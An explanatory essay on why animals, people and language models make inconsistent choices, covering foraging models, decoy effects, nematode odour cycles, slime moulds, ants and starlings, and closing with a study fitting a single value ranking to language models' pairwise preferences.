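Researchers have disagreed about whether persistence is necessary. According to Fawcett and colleagues, Waksberg and others argued that animals with irregular preferences could outcompete consistent ones even when today's options don't predict tomorrow's. But the model Waksberg and others used included only rules that ignored an animal's current energy reserves, and Fawcett and colleagues reply that this left out the optimal rule. An inconsistent rule could beat a few inferior ones and still not be the rule that selection would produce.

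### When time has a price

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can break both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, even when hunger and danger play no part. According to a University of Bristol announcement, the model assumes that current options are a guide to those available in the near future, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle.

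Handling time matters because an animal that is busy with one item can't look for others. The cost of that time depends on the background rate, which is the gain per minute the animal can expect elsewhere. An item's net value is

energy gained − background rate × minutes spent

A slow but large item is a good choice when there is little else to eat and a poor one when food is plentiful.

In another invented example, item a gives 2 units of energy and takes 1 minute, item b gives 5 units and takes 3 minutes, and item c gives 9 units and takes 6 minutes. Suppose that finding a and b together indicates a background rate of 1.6 units per minute, b and c together a rate of 1.5, and a and c together a rate of 1.0.

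| Pair on offer | Background rate | Net value of a | Net value of b | Net value of c | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | a |
| b and c | 1.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 | b |
| a and c | 1.0 | 1 | – | 3 | c |

The animal should choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, because each choice is the best given what the animal can infer about its surroundings from that pair.

The cycle arises because the animal uses different background rates for different pairs. If the rate stays fixed, each item has one net value, so the preferences are transitive. The ranking is a, b, c above 1.5 units per minute; b, a, c between 1.4 and 1.5; b, c, a between about 1.33 and 1.4; and c, b, a below that, with ties at the boundaries.

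The animal wouldn't need to learn a separate rate for every pair, because a single fact about where b grows is enough to produce the cycle. Suppose b grows only where food is plentiful, so the background rate is 1.55 when b is present and 1.0 when it is absent. At 1.55, the net values of a, b and c are 0.45, 0.35 and −0.3, so the animal should still choose a over b and b over c. When b is absent, it should choose c over a, as before.

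These examples assume the background rates. In the model of McNamara and colleagues, the information comes from how likely each food is to appear or disappear. An item on offer now may soon be gone, or a better one may soon return, and either possibility changes the value of spending several minutes on something else. The University of Bristol announcement compares the animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer might prefer house B to house A when only those two are available, yet do better to buy A when house C is also available, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

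McNamara and colleagues found cycles only for some combinations of food values and probabilities. So their result proves that an animal can choose in a circle while maximising its food gain, but it doesn't imply that cycles should be common.

### Are real animals doing this?

In a typical laboratory test, the experimenter decides which options appear next, and the current pair doesn't help predict them. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals may choose as if it did, because their rules of choice formed in environments where foods tend to remain available. The insurance version of this idea might apply to the gray jays, whose options differed in both food and apparent danger.

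That explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, because a biologist can make almost any inconsistency look adaptive by inventing an environment in which the options carried the right information. To support it for the gray jays, someone would need to show that the choice between one raisin close by and three raisins deeper in a tube resembles a situation in which the birds' ancestors had reason to expect a different future than they did with the other pairs of options.

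Tanya Latty, a behavioural ecologist who has found that slime moulds change their food preferences when another option appears, offers a related explanation in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014). In the wild, an animal rarely meets all its options at once, so it usually has to decide whether to spend time on the item in front of it or keep looking. Some odd choices may arise because the animal applies a rule suited to that decision in an experiment that presents several items side by side. This explanation differs from the model of McNamara and colleagues, in which the cycle is the best response to what the animal learns from the pair on offer.

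Some researchers also dispute whether these cases break the rules at all. The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that there are more than three options once the chances of options appearing and disappearing are counted. Huneman and Martens (2017) likewise argue in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* that many such cases can be redescribed as consistent.

Based on the adaptive account, Fawcett and colleagues predict that these biases should be stronger in species that depend on patchy, short-lived foods such as fruit and nectar than in grazers whose food is stable and widespread. Hummingbirds and fruit bats do change their preferences when a decoy appears, but this is a weak test of the prediction because few species have been through comparable experiments, and differences in their nervous systems could produce the same pattern.

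A better test would control what the options predict. Latty suggests training animals to forage for items with different probabilities of disappearing and reappearing. One group could live where finding a and c together usually means food is scarce, and another where it usually means food is plentiful. Both groups would be equally well fed. If animals learn what the pairs predict, the first group should choose the large, slow item more often, and the second group the quick one. If the rule is inherited and inflexible, training might change nothing. For that case, Fawcett and colleagues propose breeding fruit flies or nematode worms for many generations under different patterns of environmental change.

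## Why might a chooser with limited powers do better by comparing options?

A chooser who can't judge values exactly can learn about two options by comparing them with a third, even if the third has no bearing on what the chooser can expect later. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) used this idea in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* to argue that people who respond to decoys are making good use of imperfect perception.

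### What an option gains by beating another

Suppose the values of options A, B and D are independent draws from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A chooser who knows only this should expect each option to be worth 1/2. If the chooser then learns that B is better than D, B's expected value rises to 2/3, the average for the larger of two such draws. A's expected value is still 1/2, so the chooser should take B.

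Howes and colleagues derive a related result that doesn't need every value to be equally likely. Three values from the same distribution can fall in six equally likely orders. B is better than D in three of them, listed here from best to worst: B, A, D; B, D, A; and A, B, D. B is also better than A in two of those three, so if B is better than D, it has a 2/3 chance of being better than A. A chooser who tosses a coin between A and B, but always takes B when D is added and is worse than B, violates regularity.

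The comparison helps less when the chooser already knows more. It adds nothing if the chooser knows B's exact value, and little if D is obviously poor. For example, if D is worth 0.1, learning that B beats it raises B's expected value only to 0.55.

The inference also depends on how D came to be on the menu. If a seller makes D by copying B and spoiling it slightly, B will beat D whether B is good or bad, so B's expected value stays at 1/2. But a seller who wants to get rid of unwanted stock might always put D just below the worse of the two original options. If D is just below B, B would then be the worse one. B's expected value would be 1/3 and A's 2/3, so the chooser should take A.

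Experimenters choose decoys to favour the target, and a participant who knew that would have no reason to shift towards it. If the shift is adaptive, people in the laboratory must be applying a rule that formed where third options were mostly ordinary draws from what was available. Shops are a doubtful example, since sellers choose which products to display together. If the shift is an inference, it should fade when people learn that the decoys are planted.

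### Two imperfect readings of the same menu

The full model of Howes and colleagues concerns gambles, each with a probability of winning and a prize. The chooser goes through three steps:

1. Estimate each gamble's expected value, which is the probability times the prize, with some random error.
2. For each pair of gambles, note which has the higher probability and which has the higher prize, or that they are about equal. Some of these comparisons may be wrong.
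3. Work out how much each gamble is worth on average, given both sets of readings and the kinds of gamble that are common in the environment. Choose the one worth most.

The comparisons help because their errors are partly independent of the errors in the calculation. Comparing 83% with 78% is also easier than multiplying 0.83 by 12. For the third step, Howes and colleagues simulated billions of random menus and recorded the average true values behind each combination of readings. They claim only that a chooser who approximates the result will show the same effects, not that people carry out such a simulation.

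The comparisons alone show where most of the effects come from. Suppose, for illustration, that probabilities and prizes (on a suitable scale) are independent draws from 0 to 1. The highest of three draws then averages 3/4, the middle 1/2 and the lowest 1/4. Each gamble's expected value is its average probability times its average prize. In the table, the target has a higher probability than the competitor but a smaller prize.

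| Third gamble | Target | Competitor | Third gamble's own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22 | – |
| Worse than the target on both attributes | 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.38 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.19 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.13 |
| Higher probability than the target, smaller prize | 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.19 | 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.19 |
| Better than the target on both attributes, but unavailable | 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.13 | 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.19 | 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.38 |

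The second row is the ordinary decoy effect, which psychologists call the attraction effect. In a 1991 experiment by Douglas Wedell, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, both worth about $10 on average. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both. In about 20% of such pairs of choices, one with each decoy, people took the gamble that beat the decoy both times. The model of Howes and colleagues reproduced Wedell's results to within 1.2 percentage points on average. Neither the model nor people showed an effect in a control condition where the decoy's position favoured neither gamble.

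The third row is the compromise effect, in which people favour an option that lies between two extremes. A gamble with a middling probability and a middling prize is worth more on average than one that is best on one and worst on the other, at least when probability and prize vary independently. But if higher probabilities always came with smaller prizes, so that every gamble had the same expected value, favouring the middle one would bring no benefit.

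The similarity effect has a different cause. When the third option is nearly identical to the target and about as good, it draws some choices away from the target, just as salmon drew diners away from trout. This can happen without the chooser inferring anything about the options' value.

The evidence on the phantom decoy, in the last row, is mixed. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* describes an experiment in which people studied three gambles for eight seconds. One then disappeared, and they had two seconds to choose between the others. As the model predicts, they chose the target less often when the missing gamble had been better than it. But Howes and colleagues also discuss experiments with consumer products in which phantoms mostly had the opposite effect. In one, 79 of 262 participants moved clearly towards the target and only 27 moved clearly away. The model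 does not straightforwardly explain this.

### Do the comparisons pay?

In simulations, a chooser who both calculated and compared options earned at least as much as one who only calculated. When the calculation was exact, the comparisons made no difference. As errors in the calculation grew, both choosers earned less, but the one who ignored comparisons lost more.

Chen, Chang and Howes's 2021 paper *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making* showed that a learner could discover this by trial and error. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, on sets of three randomly drawn gambles. Before choosing, the agent could estimate one gamble's value or compare two gambles on one attribute, each for a small penalty. It gained a point for choosing the best gamble and lost one otherwise.

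The agent learned to use comparisons and chose more valuable gambles than an agent that could only calculate. When Chen and colleagues tested it on Wedell's menus, it showed the attraction effect. Nobody had planted decoys in its training menus, so comparisons had been informative there, and the agent kept using them in the test, where they weren't.

Howes and colleagues also apply their model to time pressure by assuming that hurry makes comparisons less reliable, which should weaken the attraction and compromise effects. Both effects were weaker in an experiment when people had as little as two seconds to view the options instead of eight, and capuchins stopped responding to a decoy when they had to hurry. But the prediction depends heavily on the assumption, because the same model would predict stronger decoy effects if hurry mainly made the calculation noisier.

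The wider evidence gives some support to treating the similarity effect separately. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, a review by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, reports that tight deadlines weaken the attraction and compromise effects, while the similarity effect can appear when people have only a quarter of a second to decide. That makes sense if the attraction and compromise effects depend on comparing attributes and the similarity effect does not.

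### How favouring the local winner can produce a cycle

Noise can also make it worthwhile to choose in a circle. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied a chooser who considers one attribute at a time, adds up each option's values, and gives less weight to whichever value is lower on each attribute. Suppose three options have these values on three attributes:

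- A: 3, 2, 1
- B: 2, 1, 3
- C: 1, 3, 2

If option A has values of 3, 2 and 1 on three attributes, B has 2, 1 and 3, and C has 1, 3 and 2, each adds up to 6. When two options are compared and the lower value on each attribute is halved, A beats B by 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 to 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A. Each winner is ahead by 1 point on two attributes and behind by 2 points on the third.

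Discounting lower values throws away information, which is a mistake if the only noise is in perceiving the values. But it can help if some noise arises later, after the chooser has started adding. Suppose one option has values 6, 5 and 4, and another has 5, 4 and 5. Their true totals are 15 and 14, so a small late error could reverse their order. If the lower value in each pair counts for half, the totals become 13 and 9.5, and the same error is much less likely to reverse them. Discounting doesn't help with every choice, but in simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, some discounting gave the highest accuracy whenever there was late noise, and the best amount increased with that noise.

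Tsetsos and colleagues then tested for cycles in 21 people who chose between job candidates whose qualities were shown as bars of different heights. Eleven people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Only three broke the stricter limit that applies to mixtures of rankings, although the researchers consider that test too conservative for their data. In an earlier experiment with 28 people, the average choice rates around the cycle were 61%, 63% and 62%, which add up to 1.86, so a mixture could have produced them. Someone who chose by one randomly picked attribute each time would cycle just as the adviser with three meeting places did. But people were highly accurate when one candidate really was better, which suggests that they were doing more than that.

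*Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* (Baker, Griffith and Lepora, 2022) models choosers that gather evidence until they are confident enough to stop, and that lose more reward the longer they take. With three or more options, the evidence needed to choose one can depend on the evidence for the others. A chooser tuned to maximise its reward in this way can violate both independence of irrelevant alternatives and regularity.

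### Spending a limited signal on the values at hand

A nerve cell can fire only so fast. If its firing rate represented everything from a crumb to a feast on one fixed scale, two similar meals would produce almost the same signal. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021), in *Resource-rational decision making*, review calculations showing that a chooser with a limited number of signal levels should devote most of them to the values it meets most often. More precise signals also take more energy, and Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that inconsistent choice reflects an optimal trade-off between the precision of the brain's signals and the energy they use.

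Researchers have proposed several codes of this kind. In range adaptation, an option's signal is its value divided by the gap between the highest and lowest values on offer. In divisive normalisation, the signal is the option's value divided by the sum of all the values. Suppose two good options are worth 55 and 50, and a third is worth either 18 or 40.

| Third option | Gap between the good options, range code | Gap between the good options, divisive code |
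|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5/37 = 0.135 | 5/123 = 0.041 |
| 40 | 5/15 = 0.333 | 5/145 = 0.034 |

If the noise in the signal stays the same, a larger gap makes the better option easier to pick. A more valuable third option should therefore improve choices under the range code and worsen them under the divisive code.

*Mechanisms of Context Effects in Multi-alternative Decisions* (Tohidi-Moghaddam, 2025) describes studies of monkeys in which cells in one brain area responded less to a fixed reward as the total value of the other rewards on offer rose. Cells in another area adjusted their responses to cover the range of rewards the monkey had recently encountered.

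Both codes make options within a familiar set easier to tell apart, but they risk mistakes when options come from different sets. For example, an animal might always meet foods worth 10 and 12 together, and foods worth 20 and 60 together. On a fixed scale covering all four, with a range of 50, the signals for 10 and 12 would differ by only 0.04 units. With a separate range code for each pair, they would differ by a full unit. But the animal would then have learned a signal of 6 for the food worth 12 (12 divided by 2) and 0.5 for the food worth 20 (20 divided by 40). If it later met these two foods together and relied on the learned signals, it would take the worse one. The divisive code leads to the same mistake, with signals of about 0.55 and 0.25.

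Neither code fully fits people's behaviour. Tohidi-Moghaddam taught 98 people the values of coloured coins in sets of three, including the values in the table. People gave lower estimates for the two better coins when the third was worth more, as the divisive code predicts. But many also distinguished the two better coins more sharply, which that code doesn't predict. The model that fitted best assumes people compare each coin with others they remember. The distortion was present before people began choosing, and it didn't depend on whether the third coin was on offer when they chose. A chooser who learns values this way would carry the distortion into new combinations.

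Other evidence for effects of this kind has proved fragile. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reanalyzed data from 144 people to test earlier reports that a more valuable third gamble helped people choose between two others. The same apparent benefit occurred in trials that never showed the third gamble. This benefit came from how the experimenters had matched up the gambles, and after correction only a modest effect in the opposite direction remained.

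### A map of where decoys work

Most decoy experiments test a few hand-picked decoys, which makes it hard to tell whether attraction, compromise and similarity effects are separate phenomena. In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) tested decoys across almost the full range of quality and price. People first guessed the monthly rents of houses from photographs. They then saw three houses at a time, each with a stated rent, and ranked them by value for money. One house was cheap and modest, another was better but expensive, and the third could have any combination of ten levels of quality and ten levels of price.

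Among the 189 people in the analysis, attraction and compromise decoys shifted preferences between the two main houses by about 3 to 5 percentage points. A third house that was better than one of the main houses reduced preference for that main house by a similar amount. There was no similarity effect on average. A single pattern accounted for about 95% of the variance in the maps. People who showed a strong attraction effect tended to show a strong compromise effect (r = 0.72) and a weak or reversed similarity effect (r = −0.46).

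Dumbalska and colleagues reproduced the map with a model in which each attribute's value is pushed away from the average of the options on offer. If v is the value and m the average, the signal is

1 / (1 + exp(−(v − m − c) / s))

where s sets how gradual the curve is and c shifts its midpoint. The signal changes fastest near the midpoint and flattens out at the extremes.

This can create an attraction effect. Suppose a cheap house scores 3 for quality and 8 for price, and a better house scores 8 and 3. With s at 1, c at 0 and equal weights, each house's signals add up to 1. Adding a decoy that scores 3 and 6, which matches the cheap house on quality but is worse on price, lowers the average quality from 5.5 to about 4.7. The cheap house's poor quality then looks less bad, while the better house's quality signal rises little because it was already near the top of the curve. The signals now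 add up to 1.07 for the cheap house and 1.03 for the better one.

### Can adjustable noise explain too much?

Models like these have many settings. In the model of Howes and colleagues, more noise in the calculation strengthens decoy effects, while more errors in the comparisons weaken them. The researchers set the calculation noise at 0.35 to fit Wedell's data and at 0.5 to fit the data on time pressure. The model of Dumbalska and colleagues has five adjustable parameters and can produce a compromise effect in either direction.

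That freedom is worrying because the effects change so easily. Spektor and colleagues describe experiments in which swapping the rows and columns of a table of options reversed the compromise and similarity effects and nearly removed the attraction effect. A modeller could explain any such reversal afterwards as a change in noise. The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained in 2012 that much work of this kind amounted to "just-so stories".

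The models do rule some things out. The model of Howes and colleagues can't produce an attraction effect without noise in the calculation. When Howes and colleagues set the noise using only the choices that went against the attraction effect, the model still predicted the effect in the right three conditions and its absence in the control, though it overestimated the size. Dumbalska and colleagues fitted competing models to half of the trials and compared them on the other half. Their model also implied that people with a stronger compromise effect should respond more to inferior decoys than to superior ones, and they did (r = 0.57). But two other models of relative coding fitted the data about equally well.

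This is good evidence that people judge options relative to one another, but weaker evidence that they do so because it improves their choices, since the same models would fit if relative coding were merely how neurons happen to work. Tsetsos and colleagues come closer to testing whether it helps. They found that people with more late noise discounted lower values more heavily, as expected if discounting protects them from that noise. But they estimated the noise by fitting their own model, so an independent measure of it would make the result more convincing.

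## When is an animal's odd choice not an adaptation?

Some inconsistent choices may never have benefited the animal. The clearest candidate comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them, so they can trace an odd choice to particular cells.

### A cycle among three smells

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with one attractive chemical on two opposite sides and a different one on the other two. A drug at each spot paralysed the worms as they arrived, and the researchers counted them after an hour or more. They tested 28 options (27 doses of seven chemicals, plus a plain buffer) in all 378 pairs, using 5,670 dishes.

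In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred whichever option attracted more worms when tested alone. But they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. After the researchers adjusted the doses, this cycle persisted over 14 days of experiments.

Full cycles were rare. The 28 options form 3,276 sets of three, but the data were precise enough to classify only 351 of them. Of those, 243 contained three different chemicals, and about 3% of these, or roughly seven sets, were full cycles. Iwanir and colleagues warn that such percentages depend heavily on which chemicals and doses are tested.

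The three-odour cycle could have been only a voting paradox, produced by pooling the choices of worms with different rankings. To check, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen thiazole over diacetyl. Worms with a stable preference for thiazole should have chosen it again, but most chose diacetyl.

The retest rules out a population of worms with different fixed rankings, but not worms that each draw a new ranking at every choice, because they would have switched too. A test with three options gives better evidence against this second possibility. When the third option was buffer, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When thiazole replaced the buffer, about twice as many went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol. Only about 10% chose thiazole, yet adding it raised diacetyl's share to more than half. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an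 option can't increase another option's share, and no fixed mixture of rankings can violate that rule.

### How one smell turns another off

The odours spread through the dish, so a worm heading for one also smells the other. Iwanir and colleagues imitated this by soaking a paper disc in one odour and fixing it inside the lid. A little diacetyl in the air weakened the worms' attraction to thiazole, and a moderate amount made them avoid it. Thiazole in the air had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. This asymmetry matters because if each odour weakened attraction to the other equally, the worms would still choose the more attractive one.

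A pair of the worms' sensory neurons, called AWA, responded to both odours, but less to thiazole when diacetyl was present. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided thiazole even without diacetyl, so other neurons must produce a weak aversion that AWA normally overrides. Worms that lacked AWA's receptor for diacetyl were still attracted to thiazole whether or not diacetyl was present.

So diacetyl appears to reduce AWA's response to thiazole, which lets the aversion outweigh the attraction. This doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, because thiazole also reduced AWA's response to diacetyl without changing the worms' behaviour. One possible reason is that worms have no comparable aversion to diacetyl. Those with defective AWA neurons were less attracted to diacetyl but not repelled by it.

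Knowing the mechanism doesn't prove that the cycle is a by-product, since natural selection could have favoured a neuron that works this way. But sets made up only of odours, which often share sensory neurons, violated some form of transitivity more often than sets that included a salt (P = 0.009). We would expect this if the violations arise when the same cell receives two signals.

Other nematode experiments also suggest that the worms are usually consistent. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (Cohen, Teichman and colleagues, 2019) found that worms followed independence of irrelevant alternatives in most cases, and attributed the exceptions to how particular circuits scale their signals. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports that worms offered actual food choose as if they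 were maximising utility. A worm can therefore choose food soundly and still have circular preferences among three purified odours at carefully chosen doses.

### Groups that follow their own lead

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no neurons. Its parts expand and contract in response to local conditions and to neighbouring parts. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes an experiment in which Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a choice between food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and food with 5% oatmeal under bright light, which harms them. The slime moulds chose each about equally often. When the researchers added a food with 1% oatmeal in the dark, the slime moulds mostly ignored it, but 80% now chose the 3% food and about 20% chose the 5% food.

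Slime moulds and ant colonies both choose through positive feedback, in which support for an option attracts more support. In a slime mould, tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and then carry still more. Ants that find a good nest lead others to it.

*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models a group whose members keep joining options and leaving them at a constant rate. If an option's pull grows in proportion to its support, the only stable outcome is a modest lead for the best option. If the pull grows more steeply, a strong enough flow of new support can produce several stable outcomes, and an early lead can then commit the group to a worse option.

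The group in the model decides best when the flow is close to the level at which these extra outcomes appear. That level rises with the number of options, so a group tuned for two options responds too weakly to three. A group tuned for four can do badly with two because it is more likely to get stuck on the worse one. Adding an option therefore changes the group's preferences even though no part of the group compares the options.

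Nicolis and colleagues argue that steep feedback makes slime moulds sensitive to the number of options, while *Temnothorax* ants recruit nestmates more gradually and so have steadier preferences. This fits the finding that decoy nests did not affect whole colonies. But options in the model differ only in overall quality, so the model can't explain why a poor food in the dark increased choices of the better food in the dark rather than the one in the light. The strength of slime moulds' feedback is also uncertain. From a comparison on a changing maze, Reid (2023) concludes in *Thoughts from the forest floor* that slime moulds probably rely on positive feedback less than ant colonies do.

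Individual ants may also protect the colony from decoys by not comparing nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. This simple rule reproduces the choices of real colonies. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, however, colonies did better than lone ants at a hard perceptual task but worse at an easy one. If selection favoured this way of recruiting for other reasons, such as speed, the colony's consistency may itself be a by-product.

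### A rule that pays in the wild and costs in the laboratory

A choice rule can also be adaptive in the environment where it formed but wasteful in an experiment. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings two keys to peck. One led to food 20% of the time, and its colour changed at once to show whether food was coming. The other led to food 50% of the time, but its colours did not show whether food was coming. After choosing either key, the bird waited 10 seconds and could do nothing to change the outcome.

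The six birds ended up choosing the informative key 99.9% of the time, so they missed out on 60% of the food they could have had. When the researchers cut the key's chance of food to 10%, the birds still preferred it and missed out on 80%. They wavered at 5% and switched only when the key never gave food. These choices don't break any of the consistency rules, since a bird that always ranks the informative key first is consistent even though it gets less food.

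The birds understood what the colours meant. When they could choose directly between two colours, they picked the one that guaranteed food over an uncertain one 83% to 89% of the time, and picked the one that ruled out food over an uncertain one only 4% to 6% of the time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the keys to two kinds of prey. Suppose a chase takes t seconds, eating takes h seconds, and the predator catches the prey with probability p. If it has to finish every chase, its average gain per second of chasing and eating is

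p / (t + ph)

If it can tell at once which chases will fail, and abandons those, it spends time only on the successful ones. Its gain is then

p / (pt + ph) = 1 / (t + h)

This measure doesn't depend on the chance of success. It ranks prey whose escape is obvious immediately above any prey whose fate stays uncertain, even if the predator rarely catches the first kind. That would explain why the starlings hardly reacted when the informative key gave food less often.

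The calculation leaves out the time spent searching between prey, though, and this matters a great deal. Suppose the predator meets both kinds of prey together and searches for s seconds between meetings. If its chances of success are q for the informative prey and p for the other, the informative prey is the better choice only if

s < tq(1 − p) / (p − q)

With the experiment's figures (t = 10, q = 0.2 and p = 0.5), the search must take less than about 3.3 seconds, or less than 1.25 seconds if q = 0.1. The starlings had a 25-second gap between trials, so their preference would have been a mistake even if they could have abandoned the hopeless waits.

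The case for the rule is stronger when prey turn up one at a time, as Vasconcelos and colleagues think they usually do in the wild. The predator only has to decide whether to start a chase or keep looking. It loses almost nothing by starting if it can drop a hopeless chase at once, so it should start whenever the prey would be worth the time if the catch were guaranteed. The starlings' behaviour fits this account, because how quickly they pecked each key when it appeared alone predicted which they chose when both appeared. But the researchers assume that wild starlings abandon hopeless chases. They do not measure how often this happens.

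Slime moulds follow a rule with a similar weakness. They avoid their own slime trails, which keeps them from searching the same place twice. In experiments Reid describes, avoiding the trails helped them through simple mazes but not complex ones, where it discouraged them from backing out of dead ends.

### Can any choice be called optimal?

In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues mention a long-standing worry that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain anything as optimal. In the earlier example of three foods with different handling times, the animal chose a over b, b over c, and c over a because those pairs indicated background rates of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.0 units per minute. If the rates were 1.4, 1.3 and 1.5 instead, it should choose b over a, c over b, and a over c, which is the opposite cycle. A biologist who is free to pick the rates after seeing the choices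 can explain either cycle.

Some odd choices are probably not adaptive, because natural selection can only work with existing variation, and a gene that affects several traits may improve one while harming another. Anna Dornhaus, a behavioural ecologist, told Scientific American that brains may have evolved in a way that is now hard to change, or that irrational choices may happen too rarely or do too little harm to matter.

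### Tests for an adaptive explanation

An adaptive explanation should predict the direction and size of an inconsistency from measurements of the animal's environment. For instance, someone could suggest that nematodes benefit from avoiding thiazole when they also smell diacetyl, because the two odours together indicate harmful bacteria. To support this, researchers would have to measure how often the odours occur together in the worms' natural habitat and how well worms do on the bacteria that produce them. Those measurements would have to predict how much diacetyl makes thiazole repellent.

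Iwanir and colleagues say that the bacteria that nematodes eat give off some of the chemicals tested in the study, but that the doses used may not be typical of nature. Until someone measures natural doses, the by-product explanation is better supported. It correctly predicts that removing one receptor will stop diacetyl from making thiazole repellent, and it needs no assumptions about the worms' past.

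If a choice rule adapts to its surroundings, changing those surroundings should change the choices predictably. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested the effect of experience on 54 ant colonies, as reported in Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*. The colonies first chose between a nest with a small entrance and one with a dark interior, two features these ants like. Next, 26 colonies chose among nests that differed only in entrance size, and 28 chose among nests that differed only in light. All 54 colonies then faced the original choice again.

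The number choosing the small entrance rose from 10 to 17 in the group that had practised with entrances, and the number choosing the dark nest rose from 16 to 19 in the group that had practised with light. The second increase is small enough to be chance. But the two groups started out similar, and by the end 65% of the first group chose the small entrance, compared with at most 32% of the second, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

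The colonies' choices therefore depend on experience, but this supports the adaptive explanation only if that explanation predicted the direction of the change. Giving more weight to a feature that has recently distinguished good nests from bad ones sounds sensible. The range code, which adjusts to the spread of values an animal has met, also sounds sensible, but it would predict the opposite change. A colony using it should give less weight to any given difference in entrance size after seeing a wide range of sizes.

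An inconsistent rule should also outperform consistent alternatives in the environment it is supposed to suit. In the model of Nicolis and colleagues, steep feedback does better than proportional feedback when performance is measured by both how often the best option leads and how much of the group supports it. So the steep feedback that makes slime moulds sensitive to extra options could be useful. But a group that adjusted its feedback to the number of options would do better still, which suggests that the sensitivity is a side effect of a useful rule. In the foraging model of McNamara and colleagues, however, the inconsistency is part of the best possible rule.

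Reid describes an experiment in which researchers let slime moulds explore two strips with different amounts of food, then compared the results with ten possible rules. The slime moulds' behaviour best matched a rule of exploring each strip in proportion to the food already found there. This rule does nearly as well as the optimal one and needs far less calculation. Applying this method to decoys would require sets of foods like those slime moulds meet in nature.

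If an animal chooses inconsistently because its state or information has changed, the inconsistency should disappear when researchers hold that state or information fixed. Schuck-Paim and colleagues held hunger fixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues did something similar for information by training three more groups of starlings, with the same chances of food as before.

| Group | What the informative key showed | Birds | Choice of that key |
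|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Whether food was coming, before the wait | 6 | 98% |
| Omission | A colour only if no food was coming, before the wait | 5 | 98% |
| Synchronous | Whether food was coming, after the wait | 6 | under 1% |

When the birds found out the outcome only after the wait, both keys left them uncertain for the same length of time, and they almost always chose the one that gave more food. Birds in the omission group at first preferred the key that gave more food, but chose it less as they learned. This rules out the idea that birds chose the informative key because they enjoyed seeing the food colour.

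These results show that early information caused the preference, but they don't show that the preference benefits starlings in the wild. Starlings that disliked uncertainty for any reason would have made the same choices. A by-product can pass this kind of test too, since the nematodes stopped avoiding thiazole once they could no longer detect diacetyl through AWA.

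## How consistent are AI models' choices?

Different measures of consistency in AI models give very different results. The largest models almost never make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, according to one widely used measure. About 40% of tests using another measure contain a point at which improving an option makes a model less likely to choose it. Both results can be true of the same model because the measures use different options and exclude different kinds of inconsistency.

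### Fitting one ranking to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, the researchers described two outcomes, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They typically asked each question ten times, repeated it with the options swapped, and pooled the answers.

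They then fitted a single-ranking model of the Thurstone kind. Each outcome x gets an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both spreads are 1 and x is worth 1 more than y, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, too many to test cheaply, so a program chose which pairs to ask about next. It favoured outcomes that had similar fitted values and few comparisons so far.

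The choices of more capable models fit a single ranking better. The fitted values predicted more of the choices the researchers held back from the fit, and fewer randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed cycles. The chance of a cycle was below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. The rankings of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also stayed similar when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow.

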